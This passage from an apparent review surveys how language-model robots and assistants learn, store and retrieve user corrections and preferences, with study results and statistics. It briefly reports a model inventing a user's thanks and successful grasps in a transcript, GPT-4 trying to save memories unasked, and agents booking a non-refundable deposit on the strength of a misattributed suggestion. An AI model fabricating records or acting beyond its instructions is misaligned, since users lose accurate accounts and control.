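In one demonstration, the robot brought a user some juice and then, on request, went back for a cup. The user pointed out that it had two hands and could carry both at once. In the improved transcript, the robot takes the juice in its left hand and the cup in its right, and the user replies, "Thanks, that was much quicker." The model invented the successful grasps and the thanks to show what a good episode would look like. Such a transcript may be an effective example for a language model, but it would mislead anyone who read it later to find out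 what the user had said.

The best-known case from the study involves a ladder. A user wanted to clean the top of the fridge, and the robot brought only a sponge, as it had in the handwritten examples for cleaning a table and a counter. The user needed the ladder as well, and told the robot always to bring it for work on high surfaces. The model then wrote a transcript in which the robot brings the sponge and the ladder without a second request. Bärmann and colleagues followed this with several new requests:

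| Request | Did the robot bring the ladder? |
|---|---|
| Clean the top of the dishwasher | Yes |
| Help clean the kitchen counter | No |
| Fetch cereal for the topmost shelf | Yes |
| Fetch cereal for the shelf | No |

The robot applied the lesson to another high surface and to a different kind of task, and it left the ladder behind when the user didn't need it, but the improved transcript contains no general rule about high surfaces. Its only explanation is the robot's remark that the ladder is for reaching the top of the fridge. GPT-4 had to infer the scope of the lesson again for every request, from one example and what it had learned about kitchens in training. A sentence such as "Bring the ladder for high surfaces" would make the scope explicit, and a user could check it without reading Python.

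Bärmann and colleagues also tested storing the original transcript unchanged. In the ladder scenario, the robot never brought the ladder without being asked, even though the transcript given to GPT-4 still contained the user's advice. It copied the recorded behavior, including waiting for the user to ask. Language models tend to continue patterns in their examples, so a robot given a record of a mistake can repeat it. This is a reason to keep the raw transcript as evidence but give the planner something else to act on.

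The results were less clear-cut in simulation, where an arm moved colored blocks and bowls. On instructions that the handwritten examples did not cover, GPT-4 succeeded at the first attempt 86.7% of the time with unchanged transcripts and 85.0% with improved ones. On instructions that the examples did cover, the weaker GPT-3.5 succeeded 80.0% of the time with unchanged transcripts and 87.5% with improved ones. Bärmann and colleagues concluded that unchanged transcripts were enough only for the stronger model and only for small changes, such as a new value for one setting. Current models, which were not available for this study, may be better at following advice inside an example.

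Both kinds of learning helped the weaker model most. Without any learning, GPT-3.5 succeeded at the first attempt on 43.8% of familiar instructions and 43.3% of new ones. With improved transcripts, it reached 87.5% and 70.0%. GPT-4 rose from 78.3% to 85.0% on the new instructions. The robot attempted each instruction ten times without clearing its memory, which means much of the gain comes from repeating an instruction after a correction rather than from applying the lesson elsewhere. The first author supplied all the feedback.

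The ladder was also the most successful of three demonstrations on the real robot. After the lesson about using both hands, the robot brought a drink and a glass together when the user asked for "something to drink", but when the user asked for milk, it brought only the milk. The user had to teach it again. In the third demonstration, the user told the robot that the route from the table to the workbench was safe and that it could drive faster there. The robot sped up only after a second correction. It then also drove faster from the kitchen counter to the workbench, a route that nobody had described as safe. The stored transcript included a comment that named the correct route, but the model still applied the lesson too widely.

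### Corrections from study participants

In ARCHITECT, a more recent system described in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 writes the programs for a robot arm. After a correction, it also writes a "skill", a short rule in plain language or a reusable piece of code. These skills are something between DROC's entries and ARMAR-6's transcripts. Before the model writes the next program, the software gives it every stored skill and a log of what the robot did in earlier attempts.

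Six participants taught the robot to stand a cup upright on a table and then to stand a box upright on a shelf. With no stored skills, the robot needed an average of 4.67 corrections per trial. With the skills from the participant's own earlier session, it needed 0.83, and three of the six participants didn't have to correct it at all. In another test, nobody could correct the robot during the box task. It failed for all six participants without the stored skills and succeeded for four of the six with them.

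The robot seems to have learned more when more had gone wrong before. All three participants who had given at least two corrections on the cup task saw the robot succeed with the box. Of the three who had given only one, two saw it fail. Chen and colleagues explain that a grasp sometimes worked by luck, so the participant had nothing to correct and the robot stored nothing about grasping. The groups are tiny, but the problem applies to any robot that learns only from corrections, because it stores lessons only about the mistakes that people happened to see.

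Participants also phrased some corrections in ways that made them easier to store. One told the robot to "keep moving down until the pasta box is touching the shelf". That sentence includes its own stopping point, so it would make sense on another day and with another box. "Grasp the cup a little bit more to the left" wouldn't, because it depends on where the gripper was at that moment. A robot could ask for the first kind of wording, perhaps with "How will I know when I've gone far enough?", but ARCHITECT only asks for a correction.

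People supplied information that the software couldn't get from its cameras. When a faulty depth reading made the gripper let go too high above a surface, a person could see the gap immediately. Chen and colleagues compared corrections from an expert with corrections from a model that looked at the camera images. Averaged over eight tasks, the robot succeeded in 81% of trials after the expert's corrections and 38% after the model's. A user's corrections are therefore worth keeping even when a robot can review its own mistakes.

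### Deciding what to keep

DROC, ARMAR-6 and ARCHITECT mostly dealt with remarks that the user wanted the robot to learn from, but in a home, many remarks apply only once. To avoid storing too much, ARMAR-6's software ignores a call to `learn_from_interaction()` unless the user has just spoken, and it saves nothing if the second model finds no problem or returns the transcript unchanged. For example, after the robot had helped with the kitchen counter, GPT-4 tried to save the episode without being asked, and the software blocked the attempt. These checks don't test whether the user meant a remark to last.

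CarryOn, the system that changed its sandwich plan when the user's diet changed, stores what it learns about each user in a file. Wang and colleagues use Markdown, a plain-text format with simple headings. Each heading names a category, such as eating habits, and each line below it has a key and a value, as in "diet: vegetarian; does not eat meat", where "diet" is the key. Other categories cover the user's identity, habits and belongings. A file can also refer to a photograph of an object, so that the robot can identify the cup the user calls "mine".

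Two processes write to the file. The planner can record a preference as soon as the user states it. After a plan ends, a separate summarizer (also a language model) reads the recent conversation and adds anything lasting that the planner missed. This second pass makes the system less likely to forget a preference, but it also gives a model another chance to store something it shouldn't.

Both apply the same durability test, a prompt instruction to store only facts that will outlast the session. The user must have explicitly stated a lasting preference or given a clear standing instruction, such as "always cook 2 eggs from now on". The instructions exclude one-time wishes such as "no salt this time", along with the weather, the time and the robot's current state.

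Bob says he takes his charger "everywhere", which marks a habit and passes the test, so the summarizer adds an entry under his habits. He also says he has to leave by five "today", which fails the test, so the time stays in the conversation, where the planner can still use it for the current task. If Bob asks a week later for help packing for the gym, common sense alone might suggest a towel and a cup, but the planner can also read the entry and include the charger.

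Standing prohibitions are stored in their own category, `profile:avoid`. The planner treats these entries as strict limits and looks for an allowed alternative before it refuses a request, so a wrong entry here is more serious than an ordinary mistake. If the summarizer filed "I don't want meat today" as a prohibition, the robot would have an instruction never to serve that person meat. The prompt therefore includes repeated reminders that only lasting prohibitions belong in this category.

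A new request can override the file without changing it. If a user whose file says "vegetarian" asks for ham just this once, the planner is supposed to follow the request for that task and leave the entry alone. If the user announces a permanent change, a new value replaces the old one under the same key, and if the user withdraws a preference, the planner deletes the entry. Because each key holds only one value, the file can't list two diets if the planner reuses the key. But if it saved the first diet under "diet" and the second under "food", both would remain. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues tell the planner to delete any old keys that a new fact makes obsolete. They also tell it not to spell a person's name in two ways, because that would split one user into two profiles.

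Bob's remarks are easy to classify because they contain "everywhere" and "today", but many corrections have no such word. "Not that one, the handle is wood, wash it by hand" doesn't mention next time, although the reason it gives will still be true then. A model that applied the durability test strictly might discard this correction, and the user would have to repeat it. Storing a passing wish could be worse, because it could lead to a series of unwanted meals that the user can't explain. A strict test is therefore safer when the robot can't ask, but a short question ("Should I always do that?") would settle most cases.

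*Jarvis* (2026), a software voice assistant rather than a robot, makes the same decision with a numerical threshold. In the paper's example, a user says "I usually spend forty dollars" and later "Only sixty tonight". The first belongs in the user's profile, and the second applies only to that evening's task. Before the software writes anything to the profile, a model scores whether the user has plainly described something permanent about themselves or told the assistant to remember it, and the score must be at least 0.8. Each entry records when it is valid and links to any entry it replaced, and only an explicit correction can replace one. CarryOn overwrites the old value instead, so its file has no record of what the user used to prefer.

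A memory writer also has to keep track of who said what. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), a study of software agents, describes an assistant that made a suggestion. The user ignored it and asked when their passport would expire. LangMem, a tool that writes memories for such agents, still saved the suggestion as the user's own preference. In another case, agents went ahead with a booking that required a $95 non-refundable deposit, even though the only support for it in their memory was an assistant's earlier suggestion.

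Household robots could easily make this mistake, because they make suggestions too. In the printed log of the ladder demonstration, ARMAR-6 offered to bring the ladder and the user accepted. If the user had changed the subject instead, a careless summary could still have recorded that they wanted it. ARMAR-6's safeguard wouldn't reliably prevent this, because a change of subject also counts as the user speaking. An extraction prompt needs to include a check for whether the user accepted a suggestion, and the entry should keep the user's own words so that someone can verify it.

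### How much the CarryOn results show

CarryOn got 24 of 24 subtasks right with remembered preferences, 20 of 24 after a preference changed, and 16 of 18 with two users' profiles stored. These samples are small, so the true accuracies could differ widely from the scores. If every subtask were an independent trial, the 95% confidence intervals would be 86% to 100%, 63% to 95%, and 65% to 99%, respectively. The drop from 24 to 20 could also be due to chance. If changing a preference had no effect on accuracy, all four errors would still fall under the same condition about 11% of the time.

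The subtasks are not independent, however, so the real uncertainty is greater. A vegetarian sandwich takes three steps in this kitchen and a ham sandwich takes four, so 24 steps amount to only about six to eight sandwiches. A single wrong line in the file could spoil several steps. The scores also combine extraction with application. When a step was wrong after the change of diet, the summarizer may have failed to update the file, or the planner may have misread a correct one. These faults need different repairs, but the number of correct steps doesn't show which one occurred.

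The packing task at least shows how much the stored habits helped. With one user's habits, the planner got 16 of 16 subtasks right. Without them, it relied on common sense and the weather forecast and got 16 of 20 right. The memory therefore had only four errors to correct, even though Wang and colleagues designed the task around unusual habits.

Their larger tests used a different kind of entry, records of where objects are. When the robot sees something new, CarryOn's software rejects the planner's next plan unless it includes an update. Wang and colleagues describe no such check for preferences, probably because software can detect a new observation more easily than a lasting wish. In simulation, they moved objects and left the old locations in the file. CarryOn passed a trial if it wrote the new location and removed the old one, which it did in 76 of 88 trials with written requests and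 77 of 88 with photographs.

They then made a second request for the same object, and the planner chose the right place in 83 and 85 of the 88 trials. So in at least seven of the trials with written requests, the planner chose correctly even though the file was still wrong or incomplete. The robot's behavior alone would not have revealed those errors in the memory.

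## Finding the stored rule that applies

A household that corrects its robot twice a day produces more than 700 corrections a year. Even if extraction keeps only a third of them, the rule store will hold over 200 entries, and very few will matter when the robot loads the dishwasher. The planner needs those few in its context window. If the rule about wooden handles is missing, the robot will put the wooden-handled bread knife in the dishwasher.

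### Showing everything or choosing

Wang and colleagues' CarryOn shows the planner every stored rule, which is the surest way not to miss one. But each new rule makes every request slightly slower and more expensive, and the planner may apply it where it isn't relevant.

Software can instead retrieve only a few entries. This keeps the prompt short, but the search can miss the right entry, and the planner cannot detect the omission. Finding the right entry gets harder as the store grows, because more entries resemble one another and the search still returns only a few. In a house with fifteen rules about knives, for example, a search for "knife" may return the rules about sharpening and miss the one about washing.

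In some designs, the number of stored rules grows quickly. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026), a robot helps without being asked, following rules that pair a trigger with an action. A language model revises the rules using video of the day and the person's feedback. It is instructed to add a rule whenever the person moved something the robot could have moved, and to err on the side of more rules.

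Each rule has a trigger that determines when it applies, but the trigger can be wrong. If the person does a job that a rule already covers, the model has instructions to assume that the trigger was too strict. That will often be correct, but a person who just felt like setting the table one evening would look the same on the video, and the robot might then start stepping in more often.

### When the words match and the objects don't

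Zha and colleagues designed DROC to search its store in two steps. GPT-4 first picks out every earlier task similar in meaning to the new one. The software then compares a picture of the object in front of the robot with pictures of the objects from those tasks, and gives the planner the knowledge stored with the closest match. To compare pictures, it uses DINOv2, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers.

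In one of their examples, the robot has to open a gray cabinet's bottom drawer, which has a horizontal handle. It has stored gripper positions from other drawers, including one with a knob, and a grip that suits a knob may miss the handle. A search by words can't separate these tasks because "open the drawer" describes them all equally well. The robot needs pictures so that it can compare the handles and find the right entry.

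When the user describes what an object looks like, as in "the white drawer", DROC uses CLIP to find the stored picture that best fits the description. CLIP is the network that TidyBot uses to match pictures with text.

Zha and colleagues tested the image comparison by having the robot hang cups on a rack. The store held two sets of knowledge, from cups that differed in color and orientation. The robot has to turn an upright cup over before hanging it, but it can hang an upside-down cup as it is. The task has the same name in both cases. The colors were a deliberate distraction, since a search that matched cups by color could retrieve the wrong movement. Averaged over six rounds, the robot needed fewer corrections with the image comparison than without it.

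The choice of image network matters too, because each one is sensitive to different features. Zha and colleagues point out that an object's shape and state usually matter more than its surface when a robot handles it. The dishwasher rule is an exception, because a bread knife and a spatula have different shapes and only the wood connects them. A comparison that works well for drawer handles could therefore fail to find this rule.

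Zha and colleagues also don't describe a minimum similarity for a match. Once GPT-4 has chosen some candidate tasks, the software returns the most similar object from those tasks, even if the similarity is low.

### Scoring the action and the object separately

*From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes MEMO, a system that searches by words alone but splits them into an action and an object. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, controls a robot arm at a table by writing code for one step at a time. Before each step, it names the action and the object, as in `OPEN(cabinet)`. If the user interrupts with a correction, the model stores the advice under that name in a database called the skillbook.

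The model first paraphrases the correction to remove details that would not apply on another day. If a user says that the gripper should go to position (0.5, -0.3, 0.2) to grab the handle, the stored version might be "move to the door handle", which is more general but omits the user's exact words.

Some corrections apply to almost everything the robot does. If a user complains that the arm hit the table while reaching for an object, the lesson is to keep a safe height above the table, which has little to do with the object. This lesson would be hard to find under `OPEN(cabinet)` when the robot next picks up a sponge, so the model writes a separate entry for it under a global key, a label shared by all general advice.

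MEMO also learns from successful steps. The model takes the code that worked, replaces fixed coordinates with variables, and saves the result as a template. Code for one cabinet door, for example, becomes a function that takes any handle's position as input. The robot uses a retrieved template as a reference for writing new code rather than running it directly.

To find entries for a new step, the software turns the words for the action and the object into embeddings and compares each with its counterpart in the store. It measures the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The score of an entry is a weighted average of the two similarities:

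r = [λ₁ cos(q_act, v_act) + λ₂ cos(q_obj, v_obj)] / (λ₁ + λ₂)

Here q stands for the new step and v for the stored entry, and the designer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

Suppose the robot is about to open a cabinet and the store has two candidates. Entry A is advice about pulling open a drawer, with a similarity of 0.95 for the action and 0.6 for the object. Entry B is advice about wiping a cupboard, with 0.4 for the action and 0.9 for the object. (These numbers are invented.)

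| | Entry A (pull open a drawer) | Entry B (wipe a cupboard) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (0.95 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.775 | (0.4 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.65 |
| Weights 1:3 | (0.95 + 3 × 0.6) / 4 ≈ 0.69 | (0.4 + 3 × 0.9) / 4 = 0.775 |

When the object and the action have equal weight, the robot gets the advice about pulling. If the object counts three times as much, the robot gets the advice about wiping. The order changes at about 1.8 times.

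The better setting depends on the rule, but MEMO uses the same weights for every entry. Advice about how to move usually depends on the action, so entry A is probably more useful here. But if entry B contained a warning that the cupboard door is loose, the robot would need it for any action involving that door.

Monday's correction would also be hard to label. Its natural label is something like `LOAD(bread knife)`, which leaves out the reason for the correction, the wooden handle. When the robot picks up a wooden spatula, the action in the label matches, but so does the action in every other rule about loading the dishwasher. The rule would be easier to find under `LOAD(wooden utensil)`, but to write that label, the model would have to work out the rule's scope from a single example.

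### Thinning out the store

Fifty corrections about opening doors would make the skillbook repetitive, and some of them would contradict others. While the robot is idle, the software gathers the entries that share a label and has a language model condense them into a shorter list. Christie and colleagues call this clustering. It is a form of consolidation, which carries a risk of its own, since errors accumulate when a model keeps rewriting its memory, a finding cited in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*

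To guard against bad summaries, the model also receives any code template for the same action. Christie and colleagues reason that the template comes from code that worked, so advice that conflicts with it is probably wrong. The template gives the model some evidence from outside the text it is rewriting, which most consolidation methods lack.

The safeguard depends on how the robot determines whether its code worked. In the prompts that Christie and colleagues published on the project's website, a step counts as a success if the user does not interrupt. That is reasonable in an experiment where someone watches every movement. At home, the user may be in another room, so the robot could save faulty code as a template and then use it to judge good advice.

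The published clustering prompt also calls for less deletion than the paper describes. It includes instructions to merge duplicates, shorten the wording and keep every "do" and "don't", but none to delete advice that contradicts the template. If the experiments used this prompt, any removal of bad advice happened without an instruction.

### Tests of MEMO

Twenty people, seven of whom had no experience with robotics, supplied the corrections in 30-minute sessions. They watched a simulated arm attempt 20 tasks, such as making toast and clearing a table, and interrupted when it went wrong. They gave 224 pieces of feedback, ranging from two each on several easy tasks to 37 on seasoning food. Christie and colleagues then tested the robot on five other tasks: placing an apple on the table, pouring from a can, closing a bottle, emptying a cabinet and putting food in an oven.

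In simulation, with no further corrections, MEMO succeeded 78% of the time with clustering and 42% without it. A variant of DROC with the same feedback, but without code templates, general advice or clustering, scored 40%, according to the caption of the results chart. In the paper's text, DROC scores 28% and a system with no skillbook scores 40%. The caption is more likely to be right, because the robot succeeded about 30% of the time before anyone had corrected it.

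Templates and general advice may have made almost no difference in simulation until clustering had thinned out the store. The clearest case is "pour the can", where clustering raised success from 40% to 100%. Christie and colleagues looked through the skillbook and found that clustering had removed advice unrelated to pouring. The search had sometimes retrieved this advice anyway, and having it in the prompt had made the robot fail.

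They then used the same skillbook, built entirely in simulation, on a real arm. The robot attempted each task five times, and a person could correct it up to five times per attempt.

| Real robot | Successful attempts | Corrections per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MEMO | 88% | 1.52 |
| MEMO without clustering | 84% | 2.20 |
| DROC variant | 60% | 2.76 |
| π0.5, a vision-language-action model | 12% | none given |

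The difference between 88% and 84% is one attempt out of 25. The number of corrections is more informative, because a person who can step in five times will rescue many attempts that would otherwise fail. Pouring from the can succeeded every time with or without clustering, but took 0.2 corrections per attempt with clustering and 1.2 without. (The paper's text gives 2.76 as the number of corrections without clustering, but the table's per-task figures average 2.2, and 2.76 is the figure for DROC.) MEMO needed fewer corrections than the other two systems on all five tasks.

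The new tasks closely resembled the old ones, in which people had corrected the robot while it opened a bottle, emptied a fridge and put food in a microwave. Almost all the advice was also about how to move. The results are good evidence that irrelevant entries do harm and that reducing their number helps, but they don't show how well this kind of search would find a rule about someone's knives or diet.

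### When the planner has the right entry and doesn't use it

Even after the right entry is retrieved, the planner has to notice it and act on it. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, MEMENTO, that measures this step separately from retrieval. It uses a simulated Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in 12 household scenes. The robot's skills never fail, and it receives descriptions of objects as text, so nearly all its mistakes are planning mistakes.

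Each task has two versions with the same goal. In the first, the user explains everything. For example, the user asks for the cup on the kitchen table and says that it is a white mug with a fancy handle and that it is their coffee mug. The robot stores a transcript of what it did. In the second, the user asks only for the coffee mug, and there is another mug nearby. The difference between the scores measures how much performance drops when the robot has to rely on memory. The 438 episodes consist of 201 tasks in both versions and 36 tasks that combine two requests and so require two memories.

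Software retrieves the five transcripts whose instructions are most similar to the request. If the transcript the robot needs is not among them, the software swaps it in, so the robot can't fail because the search missed it.

| Success rate | Everything explained | One memory needed | Two memories needed | Expected for two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% | 41% |
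| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91.0% | 67.2% | 36.1% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 35.0% | 8.3% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.2% | 27.4% | 5.6% | 8% |

Kwon and colleagues emphasize that GPT-4o scores 30.5 percentage points lower on tasks that need two memories than on the same tasks with everything explained. Much of that drop comes from having two chances to fail. If its errors are independent, a robot that gets one request right 85% of the time should get two right about 72% of the time. The last column of the table shows this estimate, which is the one-memory score squared. With only 36 tasks, chance could explain the remaining difference for most models. Llama 3.1 70B is the exception, with three successes instead of the expected 16 or so.

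Independent errors are a less likely explanation for failures on tasks that need three memories. GPT-4o completed 22.0% of 41 such tasks, compared with about 62% expected if errors were independent. Qwen 2.5 72B completed 7.3%, compared with about 30% expected. Combining several memories seems to be difficult in itself, and ordinary requests can require it. For example, "Make lunch for both of us and clear up" could involve two diets, a favorite cup and the rule about wooden handles.

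The models did much better with objects than with routines. They could usually work out which mug was the coffee mug, but they had more trouble with requests like setting up the living room for a movie night, which depend on several objects and places, sometimes in a particular order. Routines didn't involve more objects on average, so task length doesn't explain the difference. Often the planner had the right transcript but followed common sense instead. In one case, a user asked the robot to set up the candle for a cozy evening, and it put the candle on a table in the TV room. The user's routine was to put it on a chair first and then on a table.

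Few real people would have that routine. GPT-4o generated the preferences to fit existing robot tasks, so some of them are arbitrary. Kwon and colleagues also discarded 31 tasks that GPT-4o had failed five times in a row, which favors GPT-4o in the comparison. But the remaining tasks are reasonable. Four undergraduates completed all 20 of the tasks they tried, including some of the hardest, using the same five transcripts that the models received.

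### More memories, worse plans

All the models succeeded less often as Kwon and colleagues gave them more transcripts, even though the right one was always included. The decline was steepest for routines. Showing the planner every stored rule risks a similar decline, though it might be smaller because a one-line rule is much shorter than a transcript.

In a separate test, Kwon and colleagues asked the models to state which piece of personal knowledge a request depended on, without planning anything. The models could usually do this even with a long prompt. GPT-4o was right 100% of the time with one transcript and 95.7% with 20, while Qwen 2.5 72B went from 100% to 83.2%. A model that can identify the right memory when asked may still fail to use it when deciding where to walk and what to pick up. One possible remedy is to have the model first write down which stored rules apply, then plan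 with only those rules in its prompt.

Better search did not reliably raise success rates. When the software retrieved three transcripts with no guarantee of including the one it needed, it missed that one 13.9% of the time. With five, it missed 3.5% of the time. Kwon and colleagues then had a language model rate ten candidates and keep the best three or five. Keeping three cut GPT-4o's misses to 2.5% and raised its success rate from 79.5% to 84.1%. Keeping five cut misses to 1.5%, but success also fell, from 82.1% to 80.6%. Qwen 2.5 72B's success rate fell in both cases, from 70.0% to 64.1% with five.

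These differences are 3 to 12 tasks out of 201, so some may be due to chance. Kwon and colleagues suggest that a better search also finds more convincing distractors. The rating step fills the remaining places with transcripts that closely resemble the request but don't apply to it, and these are the most likely to mislead a planner.

The user's wording also affects success. On 30 tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 90.0% of the time when the user asked for a routine directly, as in "my afternoon tea time routine". Success fell to 73.3% when the user asked indirectly, for example by saying that they were about to have tea and would like things set up the way they like them. People in their own homes are likely to ask indirectly.

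Another test with 30 tasks bears on how much a stored rule should contain. GPT-4o succeeded 83.3% of the time with either full transcripts or short summaries of the user's instruction and the robot's main steps. With the instruction alone, it succeeded 50.0% of the time, although the instruction in principle included everything the robot needed. Storing a brief note of the robot's actions alongside the rule may therefore help. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did worse with summaries (43.3%) than with full transcripts (63.3%).

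Kwon and colleagues also tried a more structured store, which links each user to their preferences and each preference to objects and places. It has to match different phrases that refer to the same thing. In a small test with reworded descriptions, it failed in 5 of 20 cases, for example by creating a "mouse mat" alongside the existing "mouse pad". A search for one might then miss a rule attached to the other.

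The models tested in MEMENTO date from 2024, and current ones would probably score higher. It is unclear how much difficulty they would still have with several memories.

### Finding one person's things over many interactions

MEMENTO gives the robot its descriptions in words. Lee, Park and Lee (2026), in *Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions*, tested models that rely on visual input. A simulated robot searches photorealistic homes for a particular object and succeeds if it stops within two meters of it. The study covers 1,817 episodes in four homes. GPT-5 wrote the personal details, and online workers checked them.

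The requests make sense only to someone who knows the user. "Bring my trip to-go" means a backpack for one user, who takes it on weekend getaways. For another it means the headphones they wear on long drives, and for a third, a book connected with a trip to Belgium. Without any history, the robot looked in the living room each time.

Lee and colleagues' system, POLAR, breaks each past interaction into short statements of one fact each and links each one to the object it describes. It also stores a short note on the search, such as which rooms were not worth checking. When a new request comes in, POLAR retrieves the five statements whose embeddings are most similar to the request's and follows their links to the objects. The model then decides which object the user means and where to look.

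They compared POLAR with a robot that had no history and with one that received 15 past interactions in their original form, the relevant one and 14 chosen at random. Each cell below gives the success rates, in percent, for no history, the original interactions and POLAR, in that order.

| | One past interaction needed | Two or three needed | Similar objects nearby | Preferences changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
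| GPT-5 | 8 / 24 / 24 | 6 / 18 / 21 | 25 / 25 / 38 | 5 / 8 / 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 / 24 / 31 | 17 / 23 / 27 | 10 / 25 / 25 | 23 / 23 / 28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 / 14 / 25 | 8 / 17 / 20 | 20 / 20 / 30 | 7 / 12 / 12 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 6 / 18 / 23 | 6 / 18 / 22 | 0 / 0 / 20 | 5 / 18 / 21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 8B | 20 / 27 / 29 | 30 / 31 / 32 | 30 / 20 / 60 | 26 / 26 / 27 |

POLAR beat the original interactions in 18 of the 20 comparisons, tied in one and lost narrowly in one. Most of the gains are small, and the largest, from 20% to 60%, comes from the scenario with similar objects. That scenario probably had very few trials, because its scores are round figures such as 20, 30 and 60. The robot still failed most of the time. It had to navigate and recognize the object as well as understand the request, so these scores can't be compared directly with MEMENTO's.

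The comparison with random interactions also favors POLAR, because POLAR chooses what the model sees. Lee and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where both robots were given the relevant memory, and POLAR still succeeded more often. They also found that searching POLAR's short statements turned up the right information more often than searching the original interactions. An interaction that mentions a backpack, a retreat and last spring matches many requests a little, while a statement with a single fact matches a few requests well. This is an argument against storing several preferences in one entry of a rule store.

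The notes on past searches helped less. With only the user's earlier instructions, the robot succeeded 31.1% of the time. This rose to 31.9% when full records of its movements were added, 34.5% with ordinary summaries and 36.2% with POLAR's notes. In MEMENTO, a summary of the robot's steps made a much larger difference for GPT-4o, probably because a routine consists of steps, while finding a backpack mainly requires knowing which backpack to look for.

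GPT-5 did worst when a user's habits had changed, finding the right object 14% of the time even with POLAR. An outdated statement can match a request as well as the one that replaced it, so similarity alone isn't enough to tell which to follow. POLAR therefore records the date of each link, but the model still has to choose the newer one.

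## Wrong rules that fit the examples

A planner can find the relevant entry, follow it exactly, and still do something the user didn't want, because the entry is wrong. The entry may be a spurious generalization, which is a rule that fits all the examples the user has given so far but not what the user meant. Reading the examples more carefully won't prevent this, because a few examples always fit more than one rule.

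### Two rules for four garments

In Wu and colleagues' example, a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, and two dark shirts go in the closet. TidyBot's language model inferred a rule that sorts them by color, but a rule that puts socks and light shirts in the drawer and dark shirts in the closet fits equally well. Both rules put a beige shirt in the drawer, but black socks go in the closet under the color rule and in the drawer under the other.

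Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs in the light of evidence, shows how little the examples help here:

P(color | examples) / P(sock | examples) = [P(examples | color) / P(examples | sock)] × [P(color) / P(sock)]

The last fraction is the odds in favor of the color rule before anyone saw the examples. The fraction before it compares how well the two rules predict the examples. Suppose people follow their own rule 95% of the time. Each rule then gives the four placements a probability of 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. The fraction comparing the rules is therefore 1, so the examples leave the odds unchanged, as would fifty more light shirts in the drawer.

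Both rules fit the examples, so only prior belief can favor one over the other. Someone might favor the color rule because it is shorter, or the sock rule because most people keep their socks together. A language model's prior comes from its training and can shift with the prompt. Asking TidyBot's model for a summary first changed where it put the black socks.

One correction about black socks would give strong evidence for one rule over the other. Suppose the color rule starts out three times as likely as the sock rule, and the user then moves the black socks to the drawer. That move has a probability of 5% under the color rule and 95% under the sock rule, so the odds in favor of the color rule fall from 3 to 3 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.16, which makes the sock rule about 86% likely. If the user had moved the socks to the closet instead, the odds in favor of the color rule would have risen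 to 57 to 1.

In *APRICOT*, Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024) designed a fridge-stocking robot to handle this problem. A language model writes five candidate preferences that all fit two demonstrations, and the software gives each a probability of one fifth. It then makes a plan for each candidate. If one plan would do nearly as well as the best plan under every likely candidate, the robot asks nothing. Otherwise the model drafts yes-or-no questions, two for each pair of candidates, and the software picks the one that should most reduce the uncertainty about which preference is right.

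In the garment example, a robot using this method would never ask whether white shirts go in the drawer, because both rules put them there. It would ask about dark socks only when it had some to put away, because until then both rules lead to the same plan.

In 100 simulated test cases, APRICOT found the right preference 58% of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. Summarizing the demonstrations without asking questions, as TidyBot does, found it 35% of the time. A language model that handled the questioning by itself found it 39% of the time and asked more than three times as many questions as APRICOT. Another language model simulated the user by answering from a written preference, and this simulated user is probably easier to learn from than a real person. The method also assumes that one of the five candidate preferences is right, and asking more questions won't help if none is.

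### Four kinds of error

Several wrong rules fit Monday's correction about the bread knife. A different example illustrates a fourth kind of error. In it, a user tells the robot on a Tuesday to open the bedroom curtains at seven.

| Error | Stored rule | What the user meant | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | Wash all utensils by hand | Wash wooden-handled utensils by hand | The user moves a steel ladle from the sink to the dishwasher |
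| Too narrow | Wash the bread knife by hand | Wash wooden-handled utensils by hand | The robot puts a wooden spatula in the dishwasher, and the user objects |
| Wrong feature | Wash knives by hand | Wash wooden-handled utensils by hand | The user puts a steel knife in the dishwasher or takes a wooden spatula out |
| Missing condition | Open the curtains at seven | Open them at seven on workdays | The first Saturday |

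A robot can learn a rule based on the wrong feature when two features occur together in the examples. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes the related point that a robot can't tell from demonstrations alone whether a person who seems indifferent to a feature really is. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a study of software agents, describes cases where a third factor produces both the cue and the right action. Suppose a user gets out candles and the good glasses whenever guests come. The robot may learn to fetch the good glasses whenever it sees candles, and nobody will notice the mistake until the user gets out candles for another reason, such as a power cut.

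When a rule is too narrow, the robot repeats its mistake and the user usually corrects it again soon. A prohibition that is too broad can last for years, because the robot no longer does the thing that would prompt the user to comment.

*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in simulation. In its opening example, a robot sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of the table, and the user says, "Not there." The user might be worried about the laptop or about the edge. If the laptop later moves to the middle of the table, the original spot becomes acceptable under the first explanation but not under the second. In the experiments, the robot gets a yes or no only for an action it completes, so a robot that avoided both laptops and edges might never learn which one mattered.

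A robot's good behavior right after a correction is weak evidence that it has learned the right rule. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people typed corrections to a real robot arm over five-stage sequences to teach it preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics. A correction could fix the arm's behavior immediately, but a change in the scene could then expose a new error.

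### True preferences in the wrong situation

Researchers have extensively tested cases where a rule is missing a condition, mostly with chat assistants. In these cases, the stored statement is true, but the assistant applies it where it doesn't belong.

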